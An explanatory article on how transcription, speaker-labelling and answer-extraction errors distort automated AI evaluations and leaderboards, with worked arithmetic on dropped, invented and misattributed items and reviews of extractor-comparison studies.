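# How Upstream Extraction Errors Distort Automated AI Evaluation

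## How an evaluation pipeline works and where it loses information

An automated evaluation pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw material into scores, and usually a ranking. The raw material may be recordings, documents, or a language model's answers to questions. Each step works only on the output of the previous step. An item is the unit that receives a grade, such as one answer or one prediction. A ranked party is anyone or anything ranked in the final table, such as a model, a speaker or an organisation.

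People build such pipelines because the same work by hand takes weeks. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people had predicted technology decades ahead. Arb Research collected 475 files of non-fiction by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, picked out the predictions by pattern matching and by reading, and scored hundreds of them with contractors' help. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, reported that about half of Asimov's predictions were right and closer to 35% of Heinlein's. The files covered roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, so the scores omit any predictions in the rest. Dan Luu, in *Futurist Predictions*, graded another group of futurists by hand and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% on a list of predictions that an admirer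 had scored at 86%.

Arb's report took around eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer judged that this was too much work to repeat for many other thinkers, and tried using two language models for the extraction and scoring. A call to the more consistent model took about two minutes.

### One forecast, step by step

David Schnurr went further in 2025 by automating the whole chain, from sound file to ranking, for *All-In*, a podcast on technology, markets and politics. Its four hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, make forecasts freely. Schnurr's published ranking had Friedberg as the most accurate overall and Chamath as the least. In his results, most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip, Jason's accuracy rose from 40% in 2020 to 68% in 2025, and Sacks was the most accurate on AI.

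A Bitcoin forecast by Chamath shows how the chain works. It comes from *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?*, an episode released on 7 November 2025.

The transcription step receives sound and returns text. Tone of voice ends here: a sarcastic forecast and an earnest one become the same words.

Next the system must work out who spoke. Speaker diarization means dividing a recording by who is speaking. Schnurr's system does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise how a voice sounds, and treats stretches of speech with similar lists as one person. Diarization alone yields anonymous labels, so another step must pair each label with a name. This is a small case of entity resolution, which means deciding which names or mentions refer to the same person, organisation or thing. On the project's page for *E11* (2025), an election-night episode from November 2020 with several guests, the summaries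 still use the labels. One says "E predicts that Joe Biden will win", and the explanation underneath uses the name Chamath. At least seven forecasts on that page depend on that one pairing. Later steps receive the name as fact, with no indication of how close the match was.

The extractor picks the item out of longer text. Here it is a language model that receives the transcript and writes a record for each prediction, containing the exact quote, a cleaned-up summary and one or more topic tags. Chamath said Bitcoin "is about to break through 100,000 to the downside" and "probably has another 5 or 10% more to run". In the summary, Bitcoin falls below $100,000 "in the near term following early November 2025" and then loses a further 5–10% "before stabilizing or reversing". The extractor added the date and the reversal, which are not in the quote, presumably because a forecast without them is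 hard to grade.

A judge, which is a language model that grades each item, then searches the web and returns one of four verdicts (right, wrong, ambiguous, or inconclusive if too little time has passed) with an explanation and citations. Its explanations suggest that it works from the quote, the summary, the host's name and the date, but not the conversation around the quote, so it may miss that the host was joking or took the forecast back a minute later. Its search sometimes happens to find a transcript or a summary of the episode.

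For Bitcoin, the judge cited a dip below $100,000 on 4 November, three days before the episode came out. The summary's loose time window allowed this. The judge also cited later falls, down to about $80,600 on 21 November. That is nearly 20% below $100,000, whereas Chamath had said 5 or 10%. The judge still called the forecast's direction and structure "essentially correct" and marked the forecast correct.

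The averaging step receives names, dates, tags and verdicts. It counts the Bitcoin forecast as one more "right" for Chamath under "markets", with no record of the overshoot or the rewriting. Schnurr had two different models do the grading, and they agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades, but both graded the records that the earlier steps had produced.

### A benchmark has the same shape

A benchmark for language models looks simpler from outside, since it seems to consist of a list of questions and a score for each model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, argue that it is a measurement pipeline too, and write the score of a model *m* as a set of nested functions. Without the subscripts that mark the particular benchmark, the formula is:

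S(m) = A( E( I( m, P(D) ) ) )

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions and reference answers. P turns each question into a prompt, including any instructions about the answer's format. I is inference, where the model generates its response under settings such as a maximum length. E extracts an answer from the response and scores it. A combines the question scores into one number. A change to any of these functions can change S(m) even when the model stays the same.

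The nesting also means that later stages cannot recover information lost in extraction. Suppose that E looks for answers to multiple-choice questions with a regular expression, a fixed text pattern such as "Answer: [A-D]". One model correctly answers "The correct option is C", and another reaches the length limit before answering. The pattern matches neither response, so E returns the same empty result for both. If E(x) = E(y), then A(E(x)) = A(E(y)) for any A, so no averaging method can distinguish the correct response from the unfinished one.

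A can apply a denominator rule, which determines whether unreadable or missing items count as wrong, are left out of the count, or receive a filled-in value. Each choice gives a different score, but none gives the model credit for having written C.

To correct extraction errors, anyone who has stored the responses can run a better extractor (E) on them. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring. The responses stay fixed while a later step changes, so any change in the score comes from that step alone. Changes to the prompt or the length limit are harder to study because the model has to produce new responses.

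The recordings in the podcast project correspond to the model's responses in a benchmark. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so if 500 questions yield only 480 readable answers, a simple count reveals the gap. The source of each answer is also known, because the program itself called the model. But nobody has a list of every forecast made on *All-In*, and the pipeline has to infer who is speaking.

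### Four ways an item goes wrong before grading

Before any judge touches an item, the pipeline can drop it, invent it, alter it or credit it to the wrong ranked party.

A dropped item exists in the source but never reaches grading. The podcast website has no record of dropped forecasts, so it can't provide an example. Spicer could find some only because Arb had already gone through Asimov's predictions by hand. Four predictions in Arb's set were missing from the model's: that fertility would tend towards replacement level, that there would be active policies against fertility, that there would be a space station, and that people would return to the moon "in force". Spicer had told the model to extract only predictions related to technology, and suspected that it had excluded the fertility predictions for that reason. The space predictions had probably been merged into similar ones that the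 model did extract. If so, both decisions were defensible, but nobody could have detected them from the extractor's output alone.

Invention is the reverse error, in which the extractor records an item that the source does not contain. In the episode *LA's Wildfire Disaster, Zuck Flips on Free Speech, Why Trump Wants Greenland* (January 2025), Jason mentions going to the inauguration to "celebrate the big Trump victory". The extractor turned this into a forecast that Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, which had taken place two months earlier. The judge then graded the forecast wrong on the grounds that Trump had lost, although he had won. Jason's record therefore includes a miss for a prediction he never made. Duplicate entries are also a form of invention. The page for *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?* lists two forecasts by Sacks, one minute apart, that Democrats will abolish the Senate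 filibuster when they next hold full power. This single opinion will count twice once there is an outcome to grade.

An altered item comes from a real statement, but the extractor has changed its content. On the page for *E52* (2025), an episode from October 2021, a host doubts that Trump's media company will ever "get a product out the door", and adds that if it does, the product will reach perhaps five to ten million users. The extractor merged the two statements into one prediction. The product did launch, and the judge found estimates that put its first-year audience within that range. The judge still graded the whole prediction wrong, and its explanation was that the "normalized prediction", meaning the extractor's summary, contained both parts. Separate records would have given the host one wrong prediction and one correct one. A human grader might have treated the second statement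 as a mere hedge and reached the same verdict, so this is arguably not a mistake, but the extractor made that choice before grading began.

Misattribution means crediting an item to the wrong ranked party. Chamath's list includes the forecast that OpenAI will end 2025 with revenue running at $20 billion a year. The quote begins "The first thing he says is", so Chamath was reporting somebody else's claim. The speaker step correctly identified Chamath's voice, and the error arose in extraction. The judge missed it because its web search found a summary of the episode, which it took as confirmation that Chamath had made the claim. It is too early to grade that entry, but Jason's list includes odds that he was reading out from the betting site Polymarket, and that entry counts as right.

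The program reports none of these errors. A missing audio file would stop it with an error message, and somebody would fix the problem. But the invented forecast about Trump has a topic tag, a summary, a genuine quote, a link to the video and a reasoned verdict, just like the accurate records around it. The program therefore finishes with well-formed output, and the next step treats the forecast as fact. Even a contradiction can go undetected. The same website has an explanation on the page for *E52* in which Trump wins the 2024 election and one for Jason's entry in which he loses it.

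Omissions are even harder to notice. The list for *Friedberg* (2025) has 580 predictions, while Jason's has 456. Friedberg may forecast more often, or an extractor may recognise his forecasts more easily. Either could produce these totals.

### Precision, recall and differential error

Two standard measures describe how well an extractor works. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right, and recall is the share of real items that the extractor found. Suppose an episode contains ten real forecasts, and the extractor returns eight records, of which six match real forecasts and two are made up. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, because four forecasts are missing. Checking the eight records against the recording is enough to measure precision, but measuring recall requires someone to go through the whole recording and list every real forecast, which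 is the work the pipeline was meant to save.

Neither measure shows whether a ranking is fair. Fairness depends on whether the error is differential, meaning that its rate differs between ranked parties or between right and wrong items. Suppose two hosts each make ten forecasts and get six right, so both deserve 60%. The extractor misses two forecasts from each host and invents none, so recall is 80% and precision is 100% for both. The two it misses from the first host are wrong, perhaps because that host mumbles when unsure, and the two it misses from the second are right. The first host now scores 75% (six of eight) and the second 50% (four of eight), although they forecast equally well and the extractor had the same precision and recall for both.

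## The arithmetic of dropped and misattributed items

Suppose a pipeline has four steps before grading, and each handles 95% of its items correctly. The usual estimate multiplies the four rates (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81), so about 81% of the items reach the judge intact. This calculation is useful for showing how small losses at each step add up, but it is a poor guide to how those losses affect a ranking.

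Errors tend to cluster across steps. When two people talk over each other, the words are hard to transcribe, the speaker is hard to identify and the forecast is hard to extract, so the same few items may fail at every step. If each of the four steps fails on 5% of items, the share that survives ranges from 80%, when no item fails more than once, to 95%, when the same items fail every time. Multiplying the four success rates assumes that the steps fail independently and gives about 81%, which is near the bottom of that range.

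Later steps also repair some of the damage. A transcription program may misspell a host's name, and the matching step may still identify the right person from the rest of the transcript. If each later step repaired half of the damaged items and damaged 5% of the intact ones, about 91% of the items would be intact after many steps. Later steps can't repair items that have been dropped.

Even a correct total would be an average over all the ranked parties, and a ranking depends on how the errors are distributed among them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied a case where this distribution matters. Auditors who test insurers for racial discrimination often don't know people's race, so they guess it from names and addresses, which can misattribute people much as an extraction error misattributes forecasts. Xin and colleagues tested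 this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose registration records state their race. It was right for 81% of them overall, but while 86% of the people it labelled White were White, only 20% of those it labelled "Others" belonged in that category.

### Dropped items

Take a host who has made N real forecasts, of which a share p are right. The extractor captures a share c of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones. The host's record then holds Npc right forecasts and N(1 − p)w wrong ones. N cancels, which leaves:

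observed accuracy = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

If c and w are equal, they also cancel, and the observed accuracy is p. An extractor that misses half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones still gives the right score on average, but from fewer items.

Now suppose host A is right 60% of the time, and the extractor captures A's right and wrong forecasts equally well, so A scores 60%. Host B is right 55% of the time, but the extractor captures 90% of B's right forecasts and only 70% of the wrong ones, perhaps because B states firm forecasts in one clear sentence and attaches conditions to doubtful ones. If B makes 1,000 forecasts, 550 are right and 450 are wrong. The extractor returns 495 of the right ones and 315 of the wrong ones, so B scores 495 out of 810, or 61.1%, and ranks above A. All 810 records are genuine, so checking them against the recordings would find nothing wrong.

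The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of right items divided by the number of wrong ones:

observed odds = true odds × (c / w)

Suppose system A answers 60% of items correctly and system B answers 55%, so their true odds of a correct answer are 1.5 and 1.22. Extraction drops A's correct and wrong answers at the same rate, but it keeps 90% of B's correct answers (c) and only 70% of its wrong ones (w). B's observed odds rise to 1.22 × 0.9/0.7, or about 1.57, which puts it ahead of A. For B to pass A, its ratio c/w must be more than about 1.23 times A's (1.5/1.22). With c at 90%, that happens once w falls below about 73%.

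An extractor can therefore be quite uneven without changing the ranking. If it misses far more of B's forecasts than of A's, but drops right and wrong ones at the same rate, neither score changes. If it captures right forecasts at a higher rate than wrong ones, by the same ratio for every host, all the scores rise but the ranking stays the same, because every host's odds are multiplied by the same number. Chance aside, two hosts swap places only when their c/w ratios differ by a larger factor than their true odds do.

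When the parties are closely matched, a small difference in the ratio is enough. If A is right 51% of the time and B 50%, the ratio needs to differ by just over 4%, as it would if the extractor captured 90% of B's right forecasts and 86% of the wrong ones. Duplicates fit the same formula, since recording a forecast twice raises the capture rate, which can then exceed 100%.

### Three rules for unreadable answers

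The designers of a benchmark can decide what an unreadable answer is worth. Write m for the share of answers that the extractor could not read, and g for the chance of guessing right, which is 25% with four options. The three denominator rules then give:

- Leave out: pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)
- Count as wrong: pc
- Fill in by guessing: pc + gm

The table applies them to two models, A with a true accuracy of 60% and B with 55%, under different extraction conditions.

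| Model and extraction | Leave out | Count as wrong | Fill in at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all answers readable | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| A, 80% of right and of wrong answers readable | 60.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| B, all answers readable | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| B, 90% of right and 70% of wrong answers readable | 61.1% | 49.5% | 54.3% |

No rule for scoring unreadable answers is a safe default, because each depends on a different assumption about them. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the readable ones, marking them wrong assumes that they are all wrong, and giving them chance-level credit assumes that they are no better than guesses. When all of A's answers are readable and B's are unevenly readable, leaving out the unreadable ones wrongly puts B first, while the other two rules get the order right. When A loses a fifth of its answers and B loses none, only leaving them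 out gets the order right. When both models lose answers in these ways, all three rules wrongly put B first.

Benchmark designers choose among these rules for different reasons. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong. This keeps the denominator the same for every model and prevents a model from raising its score by declining hard questions. The rule makes sense if a readable answer is part of the task, but less so if the extractor is at fault, because the model then loses points for an error it didn't make. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which tested whether models can answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, gave an invalid answer 0.25 points because the odd prompts might have confused the models. It also published the results with invalid answers counted as wrong, so readers can see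 how much the choice affects them. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024) likewise gives its curves with both denominators.

Whether a benchmark excludes unreadable answers or counts them as wrong often makes little difference. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, excludes them, and counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% without changing any verdict. But the choice reordered the top three models in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese fortune-telling. Berriche and colleagues found a model with only two readable answers in 1,000, both right, which scores 100% if the unreadable answers are excluded and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong.

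A benchmark can also avoid assumptions about the missing answers by reporting a range of possible accuracies, which is less precise than a single figure. Counting the missing answers all as wrong gives the lowest accuracy the model could have, and counting them all as right gives the highest. For B in the last row of the table, the range is 49.5% to 68.5%. If A's lowest possible accuracy is above B's highest, A is ahead whatever the missing answers were. With 480 readable answers out of 500 for each model, A needs a lead of more than 20 right answers, or four percentage points, to meet this condition.

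The podcast project has no total number of forecasts to divide by, so it leaves out the missing ones by default.

### Misattributed items

When an item goes to the wrong party, it affects two records instead of one. Xin and colleagues derive a formula for this that carries over directly from racial groups to ranked parties. The observed score of a party is a weighted average of the true scores of everyone whose items ended up on its list:

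observed score of j = sum over all k of (share of j's list that really came from k) × (true score of k)

The formula assumes that the stray items are right as often as the other items from the party that produced them. The same sum can include invented items if they are treated as the work of an additional party that exists only in the extractor's output.

With two parties the result is simple. Let a be the share of A's list that really belongs to B, and b the share of B's list that really belongs to A. Subtracting one weighted average from the other gives:

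observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

Mixing therefore narrows the gap. It can reverse the order only if a and b add up to more than 1, so at least one of the two lists would have to consist mostly of the other party's forecasts.

When the speaker step swaps forecasts between two people, the score of the person with fewer forecasts changes more. Suppose A has made 400 forecasts and 80% are right, while B has made 100 and 55% are right. If the step swaps 20 typical forecasts in each direction, A's score falls from 80% to 78.75%, while B's rises from 55% to 60%. B's score changes four times as much because the 20 swapped forecasts make up a fifth of B's list but only a twentieth of A's. This kind of error can therefore distort the score of a podcast guest who appears twice much more than that of a host who appears every week.

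This arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that stray items are typical, which fails in the insurance data. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for that person's postcode, age and sex. Grouped by stated race, Black voters paid $2.66 a month more than White voters. To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each person's premium with the average for their stated group, then regrouped everyone by guessed race. The gap shrank to $1.71, as the formula predicts. But when they used individual premiums with guessed race, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true gap. Both the guesses and the premiums depend partly on where people live, so the White people whom the program misclassified as Black did not have typical premiums for White people.

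A podcast could easily have the same problem. If a host's voice is hardest to recognise in heated exchanges, and forecasts made in those exchanges are less accurate than calm ones, the dropped or misattributed forecasts will be less accurate than that host's average.

### Three speakers

With three speakers, misattribution can change the ranking even if the misattributed forecasts are as accurate as their true speaker's average. For example, speaker A has made 400 forecasts and is right on 80% of them, B has made 100 and is right on 55%, and C has made 100 and is right on 52%. If the speaker-labeling step assigns 40 of A's forecasts to C, and 80% of those are right, C's measured accuracy rises to 60% and C ranks above B.

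| Speaker | True record | Observed record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 320 of 400 (80%) | 288 of 360 (80%) |
| B | 55 of 100 (55%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| C | 52 of 100 (52%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |

C has been wrongly credited with 32 right forecasts and 8 wrong ones, which moves C ahead of B. B loses a place even though B's record contains no errors, and A's score is still correct. Only 40 of the 600 forecasts (6.7%) were misattributed, so the speaker step's overall accuracy would still measure above 93%.

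Fewer than 40 stray forecasts can flip the ranking. C passes B once the stray share of C's list exceeds the gap between B and C divided by the gap between A and C, which here is 3 points over 28, or about 11%. Thirteen stray forecasts, just over 2% of the total, are enough.

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the same 40 forecasts had gone half to B and half to C, B would have scored 59.2% and C 56.7%, and the order would have stayed the same. Balanced swaps can also change the order. Xin and colleagues prove that if each pair of groups exchanges equal numbers of typical members, the overall spread of the scores cannot grow. But if A and C exchange 40 forecasts each way, the spread shrinks and C still ends up at 63%, well ahead of B.

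Epidemiologists met the same problem when they sorted patients into the wrong exposure groups. Their rule of thumb was that if such errors are equally common among the sick and the healthy, they only weaken an effect. *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) gave counterexamples with more than two exposure groups, including some in which the trend from low to high exposure changed direction. The rule still holds for the two groups that get mixed up with each other. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* explains that confusing the middle level of exposure with the highest narrows the difference between those two, but can bias either one's comparison with the lowest level upward or downward.

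If stray items are typical of the party they came from, a party's score can move by at most the stray share of its list times its distance from the furthest other party. A lead is sure to survive if it is larger than the two parties' maximum moves added together. In the example, C's maximum move is 40/140 of 28 points, or 8 points, which is more than the lead of 3. The range is wider if the stray items can be of any quality: C's score could have been anywhere from 37%, if all forty forecasts from A were wrong, to 66%, if all were right.

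The ranking also survives, however small the leads, if every list contains the same share of stray items from the same mixture, because each score then moves the same fraction of the way towards the same number. Something close to this can happen when the errors are in material that all the ranked parties share. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, scores the models using annotated tool records. Its simulation introduced errors into a random share of those records, at about the rate found in a check of the annotations, and rescored the models' unchanged answers 300 times. The models' measured sensitivity to the evidence fell by two to four percent, but the rankings hardly changed, and their correlation with the originals stayed above 0.98.

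Shared errors don't always cancel out. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that some models changed rank when correctly labelled images were removed from well-known test sets, which raised the proportion of mislabelled ones. Every model is scored against the same wrong label, but a model that classifies the image correctly loses credit, while one that makes the same mistake as the label gains it.

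### Why more data does not help

Collecting more items is the natural response to a doubtful ranking, and it reduces random error. A score based on n randomly drawn items has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of items halves the error. Some extraction error is also random. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) point out that even when every group has the same probability of error, some groups will have higher error rates than others in any one dataset. This kind of unevenness shrinks as the dataset grows.

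More data does not correct the error caused by a difference in capture rates, and it can make a wrong ranking more certain. In the first pair of hosts, A is right 60% of the time and B 55%, but the extractor captures 90% of B's right forecasts and only 70% of the wrong ones. Assume that it captures all of A's forecasts and that each forecast is a random draw. If both hosts make 1,000 forecasts, luck still moves the scores by a point or two, and B scores higher about 68% of the time. With 10,000 forecasts each, B scores higher 94% of the time, and with 100,000, practically always.

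Collecting more forecasts makes this worse, because the error bars narrow around the wrong score. With 100 forecasts from B, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either side of the score, which is wide enough to include the true 55%. With 100,000, it extends a third of a point either side of 61.1%, and the true value is far outside it.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for errors of this kind. It concerns any average that comes from an incomplete set of records:

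observed average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of items that made it into the records, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over all items, which for right-or-wrong scores is √(p(1 − p)). ρ is the correlation between an item's value and whether the records include it, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. For B, ρ is 0.25, f is 0.81 and σ is 0.50, so the formula gives the same 6.1 points as before. The number of forecasts affects the formula only through f, so recording ten times as many episodes with the same extractor does not change the result.

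The identity also shows that a large biased collection can be no more accurate than a small random sample. B's 810 extracted forecasts give an error of 6.1 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of only 66. Extracting 81,000 forecasts with the same bias would not reduce the error.

Much smaller correlations do harm when f is small. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people who told a large survey in 2016 that they would vote for Donald Trump, so his voters were very slightly less likely to show up in the data. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that when data are biased in this way, having more of them makes us more confident in the wrong answer. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in 2024. The poll's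 estimates of Trump's vote were within the normal margin in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than ten standard deviations off in California and Texas, where the samples were largest.

Meng's identity covers only dropped items and assumes the recorded values are accurate. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, criticised its use on COVID-19 surveys partly because it leaves out measurement error. Misattribution needs a separate argument, but the result is much the same. *ℓBISG* (2026), another paper on guessing race from names, analyses the averages that result from assigning each person to the most likely group. As the data grow, each average converges to the value for the people given the label, which may differ from the value for the people who belong to the group. In the three-speaker example, a hundred times as many forecasts would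 give C 8,400 right out of 14,000, which is still 60%.

*Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to buy one noisy label each for many items, rather than several labels each for fewer. That holds for noise that averages out. If an extractor treats the two parties differently, the money is better spent on measuring its capture rate for each, which could then be used to correct the scores.

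### How thin real margins are

Whether these errors matter in practice depends on how far apart the leading models are. On some of the best-known AI leaderboards, they are very close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They found that deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to change the top model.

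Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, an old method for rating players from the results of their matches. Each model i gets a score θ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Finding the most damaging deletion by brute force would require refitting the scores for every possible subset of votes, which is infeasible. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculated that even trying every set of 4 data points out of 400, at one second each, would take more than 33 years.

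They proposed a shortcut, which Huang and colleagues adapted to rankings. It gives every vote a weight of 1 and calculates how much the gap between two models would change if one vote's weight fell slightly. This takes a single formula per vote and no refitting. The method then deletes the votes that most increase the leader's advantage and refits the scores without them. Huang and colleagues start with the closest pair of models and move to pairs with larger gaps until they find one that changes places. The shortcut only selects which votes to delete, and the final refit is exact, so a reported flip is certain. However, the method may miss flips when several votes matter jointly but none stands out individually.

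In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena. One prompt asked how to package Python code, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it picked GPT-4's both times and rated the difference as easy to see. The voters may have had reasons for their choices, or they may have clicked the wrong button. Removing these two votes moves the second-placed version of GPT-4 into first place.

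The narrow gap at the top explains most of this. When Huang and colleagues removed all of the second-placed model's matches, unseating the leader took 38 deletions. When they removed the matches of the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. On MT-bench, where mostly expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it took 92 deletions out of 3,355, or 2.7%. Replacing human voters with a language model as judge made no consistent difference. The problem also occurs outside AI. Under the same method, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changes which NBA team comes first.

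These are the worst possible deletions, though, and pipeline errors are not selected to do the most damage. Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random. With 1% of its votes removed, about 575, Chatbot Arena kept the same leader in 77 of 100 trials, and the other eight datasets kept theirs in every trial. Random losses on that scale usually leave the leader unchanged, even in a ranking that can be overturned by deleting two well-chosen votes.

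Extraction errors fall somewhere between the two experiments. Broderick and colleagues give data "lost or garbled during data processing" as one reason for their method, because nobody can safely assume that such losses are random. A faulty parser has no particular tendency to drop the two votes that decide first place. But if it fails mainly on matches where a short answer beat a long one, it will repeatedly delete those defeats from the records of models that write long answers.

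## Experiments that read the same answers with different extractors

Researchers can test whether real extractors fail unevenly by re-scoring the same responses with several extractors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) does this with the model Qwen3-8B and the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%, and a looser rule based on certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, probably because worked solutions contain many equals signs. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 470 answers. Berriche and colleagues report one model that scored 0.3% or 80.0% on the same responses, depending on how the program matched them to the answer key.

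Testing one model can't show whether a different extractor would change a ranking, so other studies compare several models. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that changing the order of the options or the method of selecting an answer moved models by up to eight places. But reordering the options also produces new responses, and later studies have separated the extractor's effect more cleanly.

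### Four ways to find an answer

Extracting answers with regular expressions takes the least compute. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) used 18 patterns, including "Answer: [A-Z]" and "correct answer is [A-Z]". Their program tries the patterns in order and keeps the first match. It extracts C from "The correct answer is C." but finds nothing in "Based on the context of the question, A is the most likely answer", because no pattern allows for the letter coming first. It can also return the wrong letter, as when a model in one of their examples answers "The capital of France is A. Paris", although Paris is option C. The pattern "is [A-Z]" returns A, so the answer is marked wrong.

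Scoring by first-token probabilities doesn't use the model's written response. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The program adds "Answer:" after the question and checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability of being the next token. This always yields a letter, even when the model would have written "fornix" instead of "(D)", which a pattern that matches only letters would miss. But the program reads these probabilities before the model has done any reasoning, so the letter may differ from the answer the model would have reached.

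A trained extractor is a language model trained only to find answers. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained one on 26,900 labelled responses. GPT-4 labelled the responses twice with different prompts, and people relabelled the mathematics questions and any others where the two labels differed. xFinder receives the question, the response and the possible answers, and returns one of those answers or "[No valid answer]". If a response contains reasoning first, the answer stated after the reasoning counts, provided there is only one. The training data included rewordings such as the "most likely answer" sentence that the 18 patterns miss.

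On 4,482 responses to unfamiliar tasks, the smallest xFinder model extracted 93.4% of answers correctly, against 74.4% for the best of three pattern-based programs. The gap is smaller for judging answers right or wrong (97.5% against 88.7%), because a program that fails to extract a wrong answer still correctly marks the response wrong. Patterns can also work well, as one program's did on GSM8K, where it scored a model at 80.3% and xFinder scored it at 80.2%. The other two programs scored the same model at 77.0% and 2.2%.

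A judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer and decides whether the response is correct, with no separate extraction step. It can accept "2.00" when the reference is "2", which a character-by-character comparison rejects. But if the judge returns only a verdict, it doesn't show which answer it found, so a reading error is hard to tell from a grading error.

Rules of the same type can also disagree. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee et al., 2025) shows five pattern rules applied to one multiple-choice response, in which the model boxed the text of its chosen option instead of its letter. One rule found nothing, and another took an answer from the reasoning instead of the conclusion. A third returned the boxed text, which didn't match the letter in the key. A fourth, which takes the last single capital letter, returned the "C" from a unit of measurement.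 Only the fifth, which looks for a bracketed letter near the end, found the right answer.

### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues compared three of these methods with human readers. They gave eight models, with one to eight billion parameters, the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a checked selection from the popular exam benchmark MMLU. Each model answered in four prompt settings:

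- Free answer: the prompt set no format.
- Reasoning first: the model had to explain its reasoning and then write "Answer: [label]".
- Fixed format: the model had to write only "Answer: [label]".
- Examples shown: the model saw five sample questions with answers.

The researchers drew 250 responses from each setting, 1,000 in all. Four doctoral students recorded which answer option each response contained, or that it contained no valid answer, without seeing the correct answer or the model's name. All four labelled the same 200 responses, to measure how well they agreed, and divided the other 800 between them.

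The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Free answer | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
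| Humans with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format, the patterns agree with the students almost as well as the students agree with each other, so a more expensive method could improve little on them. When the models reason first, agreement with the students falls by 13.6 points for the patterns and by 8.7 for the larger xFinder. Agreement among the students falls by only 1.7 points, so most of these responses are still clear to a person. Some contain no answer for any method to find. The students rejected 29 of the 250 reasoned responses, mostly because the responses contradicted themselves or reached the length limit, compared with 5 of the 250 in the fixed format.

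The choice of extractor affected some models' scores more than others. In the reasoning setting, replacing the patterns with xFinder raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.6 points, Mistral-7B's by 5.0 and Llama-2-7B's by 6.0. It also reversed the apparent effect of reasoning on Mistral's score. Asking Mistral to reason lowered its score from 55.2% to 53.0% when the patterns extracted the answers, but raised it from 57.1% to 58.0% when xFinder did.

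The ranking changed too. In the free setting, the patterns put Phi-4-mini second and Phi-3.5-mini fourth, and xFinder swapped them. xFinder's order is more believable because every method puts Phi-3.5-mini ahead of Phi-4-mini in the fixed format, where all the methods are accurate. First-token probabilities also put Phi-3.5-mini ahead in the free setting, despite their low agreement with the students. A method can therefore misread many individual answers and still rank two models correctly.

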